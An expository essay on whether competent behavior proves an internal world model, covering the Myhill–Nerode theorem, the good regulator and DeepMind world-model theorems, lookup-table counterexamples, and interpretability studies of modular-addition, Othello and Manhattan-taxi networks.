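A short program for identifying odd primes shows how much the source of the test numbers matters. Given an odd number *n*, the program divides 2^(*n*−1) by *n* and answers "prime" if the remainder is 1. It is right for every odd prime and wrong for only 245 of the nearly 500,000 odd numbers between 3 and a million, so it has about a 61% chance of a perfect score on a thousand of them chosen at random. But someone who deliberately tries 341, which is 11 × 31, will find an error immediately. The program is tiny and generalizes extremely well to random numbers, but it checks for a property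 that some composite numbers share with the odd primes.

The bound also doesn't help anyone find a short rule. If the usual assumptions behind modern cryptography are correct, there are short rules that no efficient method could learn from any number of examples. In practice, training sometimes finds a short rule, and some small networks switch from storing answers to computing them.

### The smallest machine with a given behavior

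Size limits can show that a machine isn't a table, but they don't reveal much about what it keeps track of. We can learn more about that from a theorem John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s, as long as we know the machine's behavior on inputs of every length.

The theorem treats two input histories as equivalent if the machine should give the same outputs from then on, whatever inputs follow. For parity, 01 and 10 are equivalent, but 01 and 11 are not, because their correct answers already differ. In a deterministic machine, the current state and the next input fix what happens next. The smallest deterministic machine with a given behavior has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. Every other deterministic machine with that behavior maps onto the smallest one, with each state it can reach corresponding to exactly one of the smallest machine's states.

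If two histories leave a machine in the same state, the machine can't treat them differently afterwards. So a machine that behaves correctly must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent, though it may have several states for one group of equivalent histories.

Edward Moore described how to find the smallest machine in a 1956 paper in *Automata Studies*, the volume in which Shannon and McCarthy introduced their lookup table. His method first groups the states that give the same output. It then splits a group whenever some input would take two of its states to different groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. For example, a parity machine might count ones from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. States 0 and 2 both output "even", and states 1 and 3 both output "odd". Reading a 1 moves both states in each group to the other group, and reading a 0 leaves the state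 unchanged. Neither group needs splitting, so the four states reduce to two, which gives the bit-flipping program.

The theorem can show how much memory a machine must have. Suppose someone tells a machine a ten-digit telephone number, chats about other things, and later asks for the number. If the machine would answer correctly whatever the number was, it must be in a different state after each of the 10¹⁰ possible numbers. Distinguishing that many states takes at least 34 bits of memory. We can work this out without opening the machine, but we do need to know what it would have done with all the other numbers.

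The theorem leaves open how the machine distinguishes its histories. For example, a machine can read a binary number from left to right and report whether it is divisible by 3. The smallest machine that does this has three states, one for each possible remainder. For each new digit, it doubles the remainder, adds the digit and takes the result modulo 3. A different machine alternately adds and subtracts the digits, starting with addition. It stores the total modulo 3 and whether to add or subtract next, so it has six states. It is also right about every number, because its total is 0 exactly when the remainder is 0. The total equals the remainder after an odd number of digits, while after an even number a total of 1 corresponds to a remainder of 2 and vice versa.

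No single part of the second machine holds the remainder, but one can always work it out from the two parts together. The theorem guarantees only that the machine's state determines the remainder. A machine with thousands of redundant states could also map onto the same three states, and its arithmetic might be unrecognizable.

The theorem also requires correct behavior at every length. The table of 20-bit parities has no rows for longer strings, so the theorem doesn't imply that it treats 01 and 10 alike. Block's machine is exempt for the same reason. If we only require correct behavior up to some length, there may be several equally small machines that don't match one another. Some tasks also have infinitely many groups of histories. To check whether the brackets in a text match, a machine has to remember how many are still open, and that number has no limit. Every real machine has limited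 memory, so on such a task it will fail at some length, and the theorem can only describe an idealized version of it.

### Adding compression to the Turing test

Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed making small size part of the test. According to Sanghi and Dowe's *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (2003), the machine would have to pass the ordinary test and also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". The argument is that inductive learning, the discovery of general theories from particular observations, is perhaps the most important part of intelligence and is what people admire in Newton and Darwin, and that good theories compress the data they explain.

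Dowe's work relies on the minimum message length principle. A sender describes a set of data in two parts, first a theory and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Sending the parities of all 20-bit strings one by one takes 1,048,576 bits, while stating the rule takes perhaps a few hundred. If 100 of the answers broke the rule, the sender could list those strings at 20 bits each, adding only 2,000 bits.

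According to *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010), one purpose of the proposal was to dispose of Searle's Chinese Room completely. It succeeds against any version in which the book is a giant table. But the later version, published in 1998, has the word "non-behavioural" in its title, which is a real concession, because a judge can't measure a program's length by talking to it. As with Dennett's amendment, Block could reply that anyone who adds this condition has accepted that internal processing matters.

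No general method can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so an examiner could never be sure that a representation was as concise as possible. The examiner doesn't need that certainty, because the program only has to be much smaller than the table. Deciding what to measure is harder. Shieber's six-line program passed two tests at once by relaying remarks between the judges, so an examiner would have to count everything a program uses as well as its own code.

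Even a fair measurement would not rule out several kinds of program. A small program might use a formula, a hash or a collection of rules of thumb. Sanghi and Dowe's program, which takes IQ tests with about 960 lines of code, uses rules of thumb. It searches each question for keywords to identify its type, then applies a method for that type. For number series, it tries common patterns such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions into a form the program could handle. For questions it couldn't take at all, such as those with pictures, they gave it the score expected from guessing.

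On twelve tests, the program averaged 96, close to the human average of 100, with 112.5 on one test and 59 on another. It is far shorter than a table of every possible question, and it can continue series that nobody stored in it, so it isn't just memorizing. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took its success as evidence that programs can specialize in IQ tests. They describe the ability to learn by induction as necessary for intelligence but possibly not sufficient. The program has little of even that ability, because its programmers supplied the patterns it looks for. A small change in the format of a question could make it fail.

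## Theorems that derive a world model from competent behavior

Several theorems go beyond size limits and are meant to show, from competence alone, that anything good enough at a task must have a model of its surroundings. Lookup tables are a useful check on these theorems, because if a table can meet a theorem's conditions, the "model" in the table may be only a list of correct responses.

### The good regulator theorem

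Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best known of these theorems in 1970, in a paper whose title is its conclusion, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In their setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds to that state, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible (it minimizes the outcome's entropy) and is no more complicated than necessary.

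Suppose a regulator sometimes responds one way to a given state and sometimes another. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always giving the response whose outcome is more common overall. If they lead to the same outcome, it can drop one. So the simplest good regulator has one fixed response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system.

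A mapping from states to responses is a lookup table, so here the table is the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the mapping can assign the same action to every state, in which case it doesn't even distinguish between them. For example, if a regulator keeps the valve on a water pipe shut, the flow is always zero and therefore perfectly predictable, but the regulator's "model" of the pressure is the same however the pressure varies.

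John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed a repair in 2021. His regulator first receives data about the system and stores some information from it. It later receives one of several possible goals and has to act using only that goal and what it stored. Suppose the goals are so varied that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states matters for at least one of them. Then a regulator that acts optimally and stores as little as possible has to store exactly those probabilities, in some encoded form. This rules out the shut valve. But a lookup table can still meet these requirements, with one list that turns data into a code number and another that turns a code number and a goal into an action. The code numbers correspond one to one with the possible sets of probabilities, although no part of the table calculates with those probabilities.

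### Reading probabilities off a policy's choices

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems with stronger conclusions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied agents that keep solving a decision task well under a large enough set of changes to their environment. They proved that any such agent must have learned a causal model of how the environment produces its data, whatever the agent's training or architecture. The 2025 theorem is about agents that pursue new goals in an unchanged environment, which requires less knowledge. For example, an agent that always sees a boiler's temperature and pressure at the same moment can plan well without knowing which drives the other, but it may need to know once somebody alters the boiler.

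The environment in the 2025 theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy, a deterministic rule that maps the history so far and a goal to an action. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, next or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

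A world model here is a list of approximate probabilities, one for each transition. If the true probability of a transition is *p*, an observer can estimate it from the policy with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof contains a procedure for this. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a sticking door is to open when a robot pushes it.

1. Offer the robot a choice between two goals: turn left first and then get at most *k* openings in ten pushes, or turn right first and then get more than *k*.
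2. Note only which way it turns.
3. Do this for each *k* from 0 to 10, and find the first *k* at which the robot turns left.
4. Subtract a half from that *k* and divide by ten.

If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. An optimal robot therefore turns right until *k* reaches 3, which makes the estimate 0.25. With 100 pushes, it switches at 30, and the estimate is 0.295. Each push takes two subgoals and the first turn takes one, so these goals have depths of 21 and 201. The theorem limits the error to 0.145 for ten pushes and 0.046 for 100.

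Greater depth can make up for a low success rate. A robot with a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 gets the same guarantee as a perfect robot at depth 21. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the error limit for a perfect robot at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability itself.

The theorem guarantees nothing for agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that no other procedure could do better. Their proof uses an environment where all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't infer the probabilities from the agent's choices. If a one-step agent prefers pushing a door to pulling it, an observer learns only that pushing is at least as likely to open it, not how likely either action is to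 work.

Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and queried them with a simpler version of the procedure, which offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The mean error fell from 0.171, for the least-trained agents and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for the best-trained agents and goals of depth 200 or more. Ten thousand steps give an agent about 100 tries at each combination of state and action, and counting the outcomes of 100 tries would give errors of about that size. So the procedure recovered nearly everything the best-trained agents could have learned, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

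But the researchers had built these agents around a world model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and computed its choices from the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent uses a model to make them. With the least-trained agents, deeper goals only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the procedure was recovering the agents' own mistaken estimates.

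### The same policy stored as a table

Suppose somebody replaces the robot's program with a table of its policy, with a row for each situation and goal. For ten pushes at the door, the eleven rows contain "right" three times and then "left" eight times. The observer offers the same choices, sees the same turns and calculates 0.25 again. The table therefore satisfies the theorem, even though none of its rows contains that number and nothing in the table uses it.

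Such a table can be small. The environment in the experiment has 2,000 possible transitions (20 states, 5 actions and 20 next states). With 100 values of *k* for each, the table needs 200,000 first moves, or 25 kilobytes at one bit each. In effect, it records each transition's probability as a count of first moves. After the first move, the policy only has to keep returning to the right state and repeating the right action. That takes fewer than 400 further entries, one for each pair of current state and destination.

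The theorem as stated assumes much more than this. It requires competence at every goal up to a given depth. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a formula for the number of goals that offer a choice between two sequences. For this small environment and a depth of 10, the number is roughly 2^2,000, or 10^602, far more than the largest store Shieber considers could hold. A real agent that was competent at all of these goals could not be a lookup table, because the table would be too large. But the proof by Richens and colleagues uses only a small set of simple goals, so it doesn't need the part of the assumption that would rule out a table.

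The small table lacks a world model in the sense of internal states that a system uses to work out what follows from what. It has no row for the goal of getting through two sticking doors one after the other. The table can't calculate what to do in that case, though an observer who had extracted the probabilities could.

Richens and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the theorem establishes the existence of a world model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use", such as planning, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. Others use the term just as loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) allows that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues' argument is weaker when they conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning a path on which nobody builds or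 trains an explicit model. An agent must pick up the information in training to become competent at these goals, but the proof doesn't require the trained agent to include a part that makes predictions.

An experimenter could reveal such a part through an intervention, which means changing something inside the system and watching its behavior. If a program stores 0.3 for the door and plans with it, changing the number to 0.6 should move the switch from right to left in every question about that door, and perhaps change the robot's route through the building. Changing a row in the table changes only one answer. Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts sensibly to the change must already have a causal model. This worry seems overstated, because a system can fail the test, as the table would.

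Alfred Harwood, who published a generalization of the good regulator theorem in January 2025, has since studied how much information a policy contains. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an observer who knows nothing about the environment's probabilities and then learns a policy that is optimal for a single reward. The observer gains a number of bits equal to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. This is exactly the size of a table with one action for each state, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions.

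The proof relies on symmetry. Relabeling the actions turns any policy into any other, so each of the 5²⁰ policies is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 46 bits. This holds even for a policy that always takes the same action, because the observer learns that this action is best everywhere. The 46 bits measure what someone can infer from knowing that a policy is optimal, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

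### Extensions to other agents and environments

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) describes an experiment with Q-networks, agents that have no built-in model and learn to estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. The networks controlled a simulated two-jointed arm and trained on only four target positions. Because the estimate for one step has to be consistent with the estimates for the next, a researcher can use them to work out how the arm moves. A new policy trained in the extracted model was close to optimal on three tasks, and the models extracted from better-performing agents were more accurate. This is better evidence that model-free training picks up information about how the arm moves than the 2025 experiment gave. But it doesn't show that the agents use a model, since the same calculation would work on a table of the estimates.

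Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to policies that choose at random and to environments whose state the agent can't fully see. The second extension covers even agents that see nothing, which Cifuentes admits is counterintuitive. The goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell. And because the agent has unlimited time, it can do as well as possible by choosing the right first action and then moving at random, so a list of first actions would be enough to make it competent. Cifuentes adds that the result would fail if the goals were about what the agent observes, and might fail if the agent were penalized for slowness.

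*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) asks what an agent in a partly hidden environment has to remember, assuming only that it performs well on average. Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, but a door is 90% likely to open after one and 10% likely after the other. An agent whose memory is in the same state after both has to bet on the door in the same way both times. It then wins 50% of its bets on average when it could have won 90%, which is a 44% loss relative to the best it could do. An agent with a smaller average loss can't be in the same memory state after such pairs of histories very often. This is the idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but it allows for some error and doesn't require correct behavior at every length.

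Block's tree passes this test easily because it never merges two histories. Nayebi also proves that if two agents perform well and make no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must match except for the labels. The tree makes unnecessary distinctions, but a table indexed by the right groups of histories avoids them. The only structure in the theorems is which histories the memory distinguishes, though Nayebi describes modularity and emotion-like variables as structural consequences of competence.

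All these results are hard to apply to an agent whose competence is patchy. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that a deterministic policy without memory that falls short of optimal will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate at some depth. For instance, a policy that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on each subgoal achieves only 0.004% of it after a thousand subgoals. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. They also prove that any model built from the agent's behavior will differ from the real environment outside the certified transitions. The algorithm checks whether the agent's choices fit the true transition probability, so someone must already know that probability to certify the agent.

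### From agent-like behavior to agent-like structure

These theorems leave open the conjecture that systems that behave like agents probably have agent structure. According to *Agent structure problem*, Scott Garrabrant posed it as a question in 2019, and it became popular when Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty.

In his 2022 version, Wentworth conjectures that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as systems become larger or more capable. The search process is a part that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and has little other contact with the rest of the system. The world model should be similarly self-contained, and the search process should be able to query it. Wentworth does not accept proofs of behavioral equivalence as solutions,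 and he counts the good regulator theorem among them. He also rejects solutions that assume the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which would disqualify the 2025 theorem even if no lookup table could satisfy it.

Alex Altair sketched a more formal version in 2024, with a condition meant to exclude lookup tables. He imagines running every policy in a wide range of environments and discarding those that perform too far below the ideal. Any policy that survives could be matched by a table with the same behavior, and he assigns tables no agent structure. So he also discards every policy whose program is longer than some fixed limit. The longer the policies run, the larger the tables become, until they exceed even a generous limit. The limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude real agents too.

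Altair would like a function that takes the length limit, the running time and the shortfall in performance, and returns a minimum degree of agent structure. Ideally, that minimum would approach 1 as policies run longer and perform better. He also suggests excluding tables without limiting length, by adding environments until any given table runs out of rows.

A proof would first need a definition of the degree of agent structure, which Altair defines only at the two extremes. It would also need a suitable range of environments, because simple tricks work in easy ones. In mazes without loops, for example, a policy that always follows the left-hand wall will reach the exit without any model of the maze.

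The hardest part of a proof may be excluding short programs that are neither tables nor agents of the expected kind. A program could guess a few models of the world, adjust its plan to work better in them, discard the models and repeat. In time it might reach the same plan as a program with a separate world model and planner, although it never keeps a model. It would probably need more computation, so a proof might have to limit programs' running time as well as their length.

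## Controlled experiments on small networks

Experimenters can start with something much easier than a proof about agent structure, which would have to cover every program up to some size. They train a network on a task whose rule they already know, then look inside to see whether it uses that rule, uses another rule or looks up stored answers. Researchers have done this with networks that add numbers, choose legal moves in a board game, give directions in Manhattan and predict the paths of planets.

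Experimenters have to look inside a network because it can get a perfect training score just by storing the answers. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so there was no rule to find. Ordinary image networks, with the same training settings as before, still learned to give every training picture its assigned label. On new pictures they were wrong 90% of the time, as anyone guessing among ten categories would be. The same kinds of network do well on new pictures when the labels are correct. They can evidently represent an arbitrary list, so, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, their success can't be explained by saying that they can represent only simple rules.

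### Adding numbers on a circle

The best understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 50 + 80 is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of the data for tasks of this kind. Some networks went from chance to perfect accuracy on the remaining data long after they had fitted the training examples. This delayed jump, which the researchers named grokking, took more training when the training set was smaller.

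In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network, a single-layer Transformer trained on 30% of the sums, or about 3,830. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 8,900 or so. After around 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

The network's late success on sums it hadn't been trained on shows that it wasn't just storing its training sums, but not what it was doing instead. The network's size doesn't help answer that question, because it had room for a table of all 12,769 sums. Such a table takes about 87,000 bits, and the network has roughly 226,000 weights of many bits each.

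Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a circle with 113 marks and a hand that moves forward 14 marks for each unit. The network adds 50 and 80 as follows:

1. Find where each number puts the hand. For 50, it moves 700 marks, which is six full turns and 22 marks. For 80, it moves 1,120 marks, which is nine full turns and 103 marks. In degrees, the two positions are 70.1 and 328.1.
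2. Represent each position by its cosine and sine. These are 0.341 and 0.940 for the first number, and 0.849 and −0.528 for the second.
3. Combine them with the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, which gives 0.786. The corresponding formula for the sine gives 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, or 12 marks.
4. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its own position and this one. The number 17 moves the hand 238 marks, which is two full turns and 12 marks. The angle is zero, so 17 gets the highest possible score, 1.

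One circle isn't enough, because 25 puts the hand at mark 11 and scores 0.998, while the correct answer, 17, scores 1. The network therefore used five circles, on which each unit moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively, and added up the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores 1.4.

The first step is still a lookup, since the network stores a position for each number. But that table has 113 rows instead of 12,769, and every later step is calculation. Levesque's summation pamphlet, with its small grid of digits, has the same structure.

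The first evidence for this account was a pattern in the weights. Of 56 possible circles, only six had much weight in the network's first layer, and only five mattered later on. A pattern can be present without doing anything, so the researchers also intervened:

- When they removed any one of the five circles from the network's output scores, its errors increased sharply. Removing any other circle did no harm, and removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.
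- They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the middle of the network with values calculated from simple formulas in sines and cosines. The loss rose by 3%, and accuracy didn't change.
- They removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines of the five circles to the output. The loss rose to 5.27. A program that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

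Together, these results are about as strong as evidence about a mechanism gets, because the researchers could calculate what the network should do if their account was correct and then check it on every possible input.

They also measured how much the network relied on the circles at each stage of training. For the first 1,400 passes, it stored answers and did not use the five circles. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its loss on both the training sums and other sums stayed flat, so the change in mechanism was almost invisible in the scores. Over the next 4,600 passes, the stored answers faded and performance on the other sums suddenly improved.

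### Why training drops the stored answers

The network stopped using its stored answers because of weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Without weight decay or a similar technique, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized beyond their training examples.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) turns this into a theory. A circuit here is a group of weights that together do one job. Suppose a network contains one circuit that stores answers and another that calculates them. Both can fit the training data, but weight decay favors whichever needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Storage needs larger weights with each new example, whereas the circles need the same weights for a hundred sums as for ten thousand. Weight decay should therefore favor storage below some critical amount of data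 and calculation above it. Harwood's argument that a 10,000-bit program can't be a table of 502 answers makes the same comparison, with bits in place of weight size.

The theory predicts that a network that has already learned to calculate will go back to storing answers if it continues training on too few examples. The researchers found that this happens, and called it ungrokking. When the amount of data was near the threshold, they also saw some networks jump late in training to only partial accuracy. The theory simplifies by assuming that only two circuits matter and that there is a single critical amount of data. But ungrokking is good evidence that the two mechanisms compete on efficiency. It also means that a rule found inside a network may not survive further training.

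The long delay depends on how the network is trained. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They relate the delay to the overall size of the weights. Networks can fit the training data across a wide range of weight sizes, but they do well on new data only within a narrower range. Nanda and colleagues also saw no delay when they gave their networks enough sums to train on.

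### Different circuits for the same sums

Other researchers have since found the circles in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both the late jump and the trigonometric formulas in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that added numbers given as pictures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how two-layer networks learn such features.

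A network that places numbers on circles can still combine them in more than one way. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes two circuits that Zhong and colleagues distinguished in 2023. The "clock" circuit multiplies sines and cosines, as in the example above. The "pizza" circuit treats the two positions as arrows from the center of the circle and adds them. For 50 and 80, the arrows (0.341, 0.940) and (0.849, −0.528) add up to (1.190, 0.412), which points to 19.1 degrees, half the correct angle. The rest of the network has to correct for the halving. When the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the combined arrow has almost no length, so the network has to rely on its other circles for those sums.

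A researcher could easily mistake a clock circuit for a pizza circuit, or the reverse. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formulas account for 81% of the variation in the scores of an artificial pizza circuit, and that the pizza formulas do equally well on an artificial clock circuit. A better test is to fit the clock formulas first and then measure how much more of the variation the pizza formulas explain. They explained another 19 percentage points for the artificial pizza circuit but at most 0.12 points for the trained networks in that study, which were therefore clocks.

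*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, but proposes that they all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Both descriptions can be right, just as Karatsuba's method and the school method are different procedures that both multiply numbers. Knowing that a network uses circles in one of these ways is enough to predict whether it will get an unseen sum right, but knowing which way helps to predict which sums are likely to go wrong if someone damages one circle.

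### Othello

An addition network takes only two numbers, but in a game the right answer can depend on everything that has happened so far, as it does in Block's conversations. Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

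In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random legal games of Othello. Its input was a list of square names, such as F5 and D6, with nothing to indicate that the squares form a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To test for memorization, they trained another network without any games that begin at C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on the full range of games was still 0.02%, although a table of its training games would have lacked a quarter of the possible games. Some positions can arise from more than one opening, so the test is stronger evidence against stored games than against stored positions.

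The researchers then looked for the board with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, compared with at least 25% when they applied the same method to an untrained network.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why this isn't enough to show that the network uses a board. The network's activity might record only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out the board from that list. An intervention can rule this out. Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the opposite color, then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the network's original choices averaged 2.68 errors and its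 new ones averaged 0.12.

They repeated the test with boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This result matters most for the question of lookup because a tree like Block's has no branch for such boards, yet the network's choices were almost entirely right.

Earlier researchers had trained a linear probe, which only adds up the network's activity with fixed weights, to tell whether each disc was black or white, and it got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained to make that distinction classified 99.6% of the squares correctly. The researchers could then change a disc's owner in the network's representation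 by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activity at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work by training seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar features.

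### A board with a thousand small rules

A network can keep track of a board without using a general rule to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end, when most of the empty squares are legal moves and a shortcut could work. The network still used the board late in the game, however, because editing its internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.112 errors on average.

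In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three co-authors argued in a LessWrong post that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules rather than a single general one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, describe one of the post's findings, a unit that becomes active after a move traps discs and then updates the network's record of who owns them. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) pursues the same idea with a method that describes each unit by a short logical rule about the board. For example, a rule might raise the score of F6 if F6 is empty, E6 holds an opponent's disc and D6 holds one of the player's own.

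Whether this is evidence against a world model, as some people think, depends on how complete the rules are. In Othello, a move is legal if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs connects the played square to one of the player's own discs. There are 960 possible pairs of a playable square and a square for that other disc. A network with one local rule for each pair would find every legal move in every position, and it would do so by computing from the state of the board. Its rules would be longer than a program that loops over squares and directions, but vastly shorter than a table of games.

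An incomplete or overlapping collection of rules should produce occasional mistakes, and the network does make some. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. So the evidence supports the view that the network uses a representation of the board, along with a collection of rules that covers nearly all the legal moves but isn't exact.

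### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network with no useful map can also produce almost perfect next moves. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

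The researchers trained Transformers on routes between pickup and dropoff points from New York taxi records. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of directions such as north or southwest. One set of examples used the shortest paths, another used paths that would be shortest if streets had slightly different lengths, and a third used random walks.

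All three networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A probe identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then applied a test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The network trained on random walks passed this "compression" test in half the situations, and the other two networks passed in a tenth or less. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. The random-walk network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

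They also forced the taxis to take detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one, the share of routes that the shortest-path network completed without an illegal turn fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The network's training routes averaged about 38 turns, so at the 1% rate roughly two thirds of the test routes would have had no detour. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make the network fail.

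In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas corrected part of this picture. They examined the inside of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. In one test, they put the taxi one turn from its destination, then edited the network's activity to represent a different intersection, from which the destination was one turn away in another direction. The network chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 tests. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of tests when the edit inserted a random intersection. They also found a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant places.

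The errors arise because the network tracks the taxi's position imperfectly. It represents more than 4,500 intersections with only 1,600 numbers at each layer, so their signals overlap. If the signal for the true position becomes weak, the signal for another intersection can dominate, and the network may output a turn that is legal only there. This happens mainly on long routes, while the taxi is still far from its destination. Such situations were rare in training but common in Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test, where the start and end points were typically 32 turns apart instead of 9.

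The compression test measured something similar. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that should have had the same continuations. The network's activity identified the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures occurred later, when the continuations led into unfamiliar situations.

When the researchers strengthened the signal for the true position throughout each route, the share of routes that stayed on real streets rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On their version of the detour test, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so a weak position signal explains some of those failures but probably not all.

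The other two networks still do poorly after the correction. The last column of the table gives the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from a network's activity with at least 90% accuracy. The other columns come from Vafa and colleagues.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression score | Routes completed with 10% random detours | Intersections identified |
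|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% |

The detour column clearly shows which network had a usable map, which nobody could have told from the first column. So a behavioral test can reveal a good deal if it takes the system outside its usual routine.

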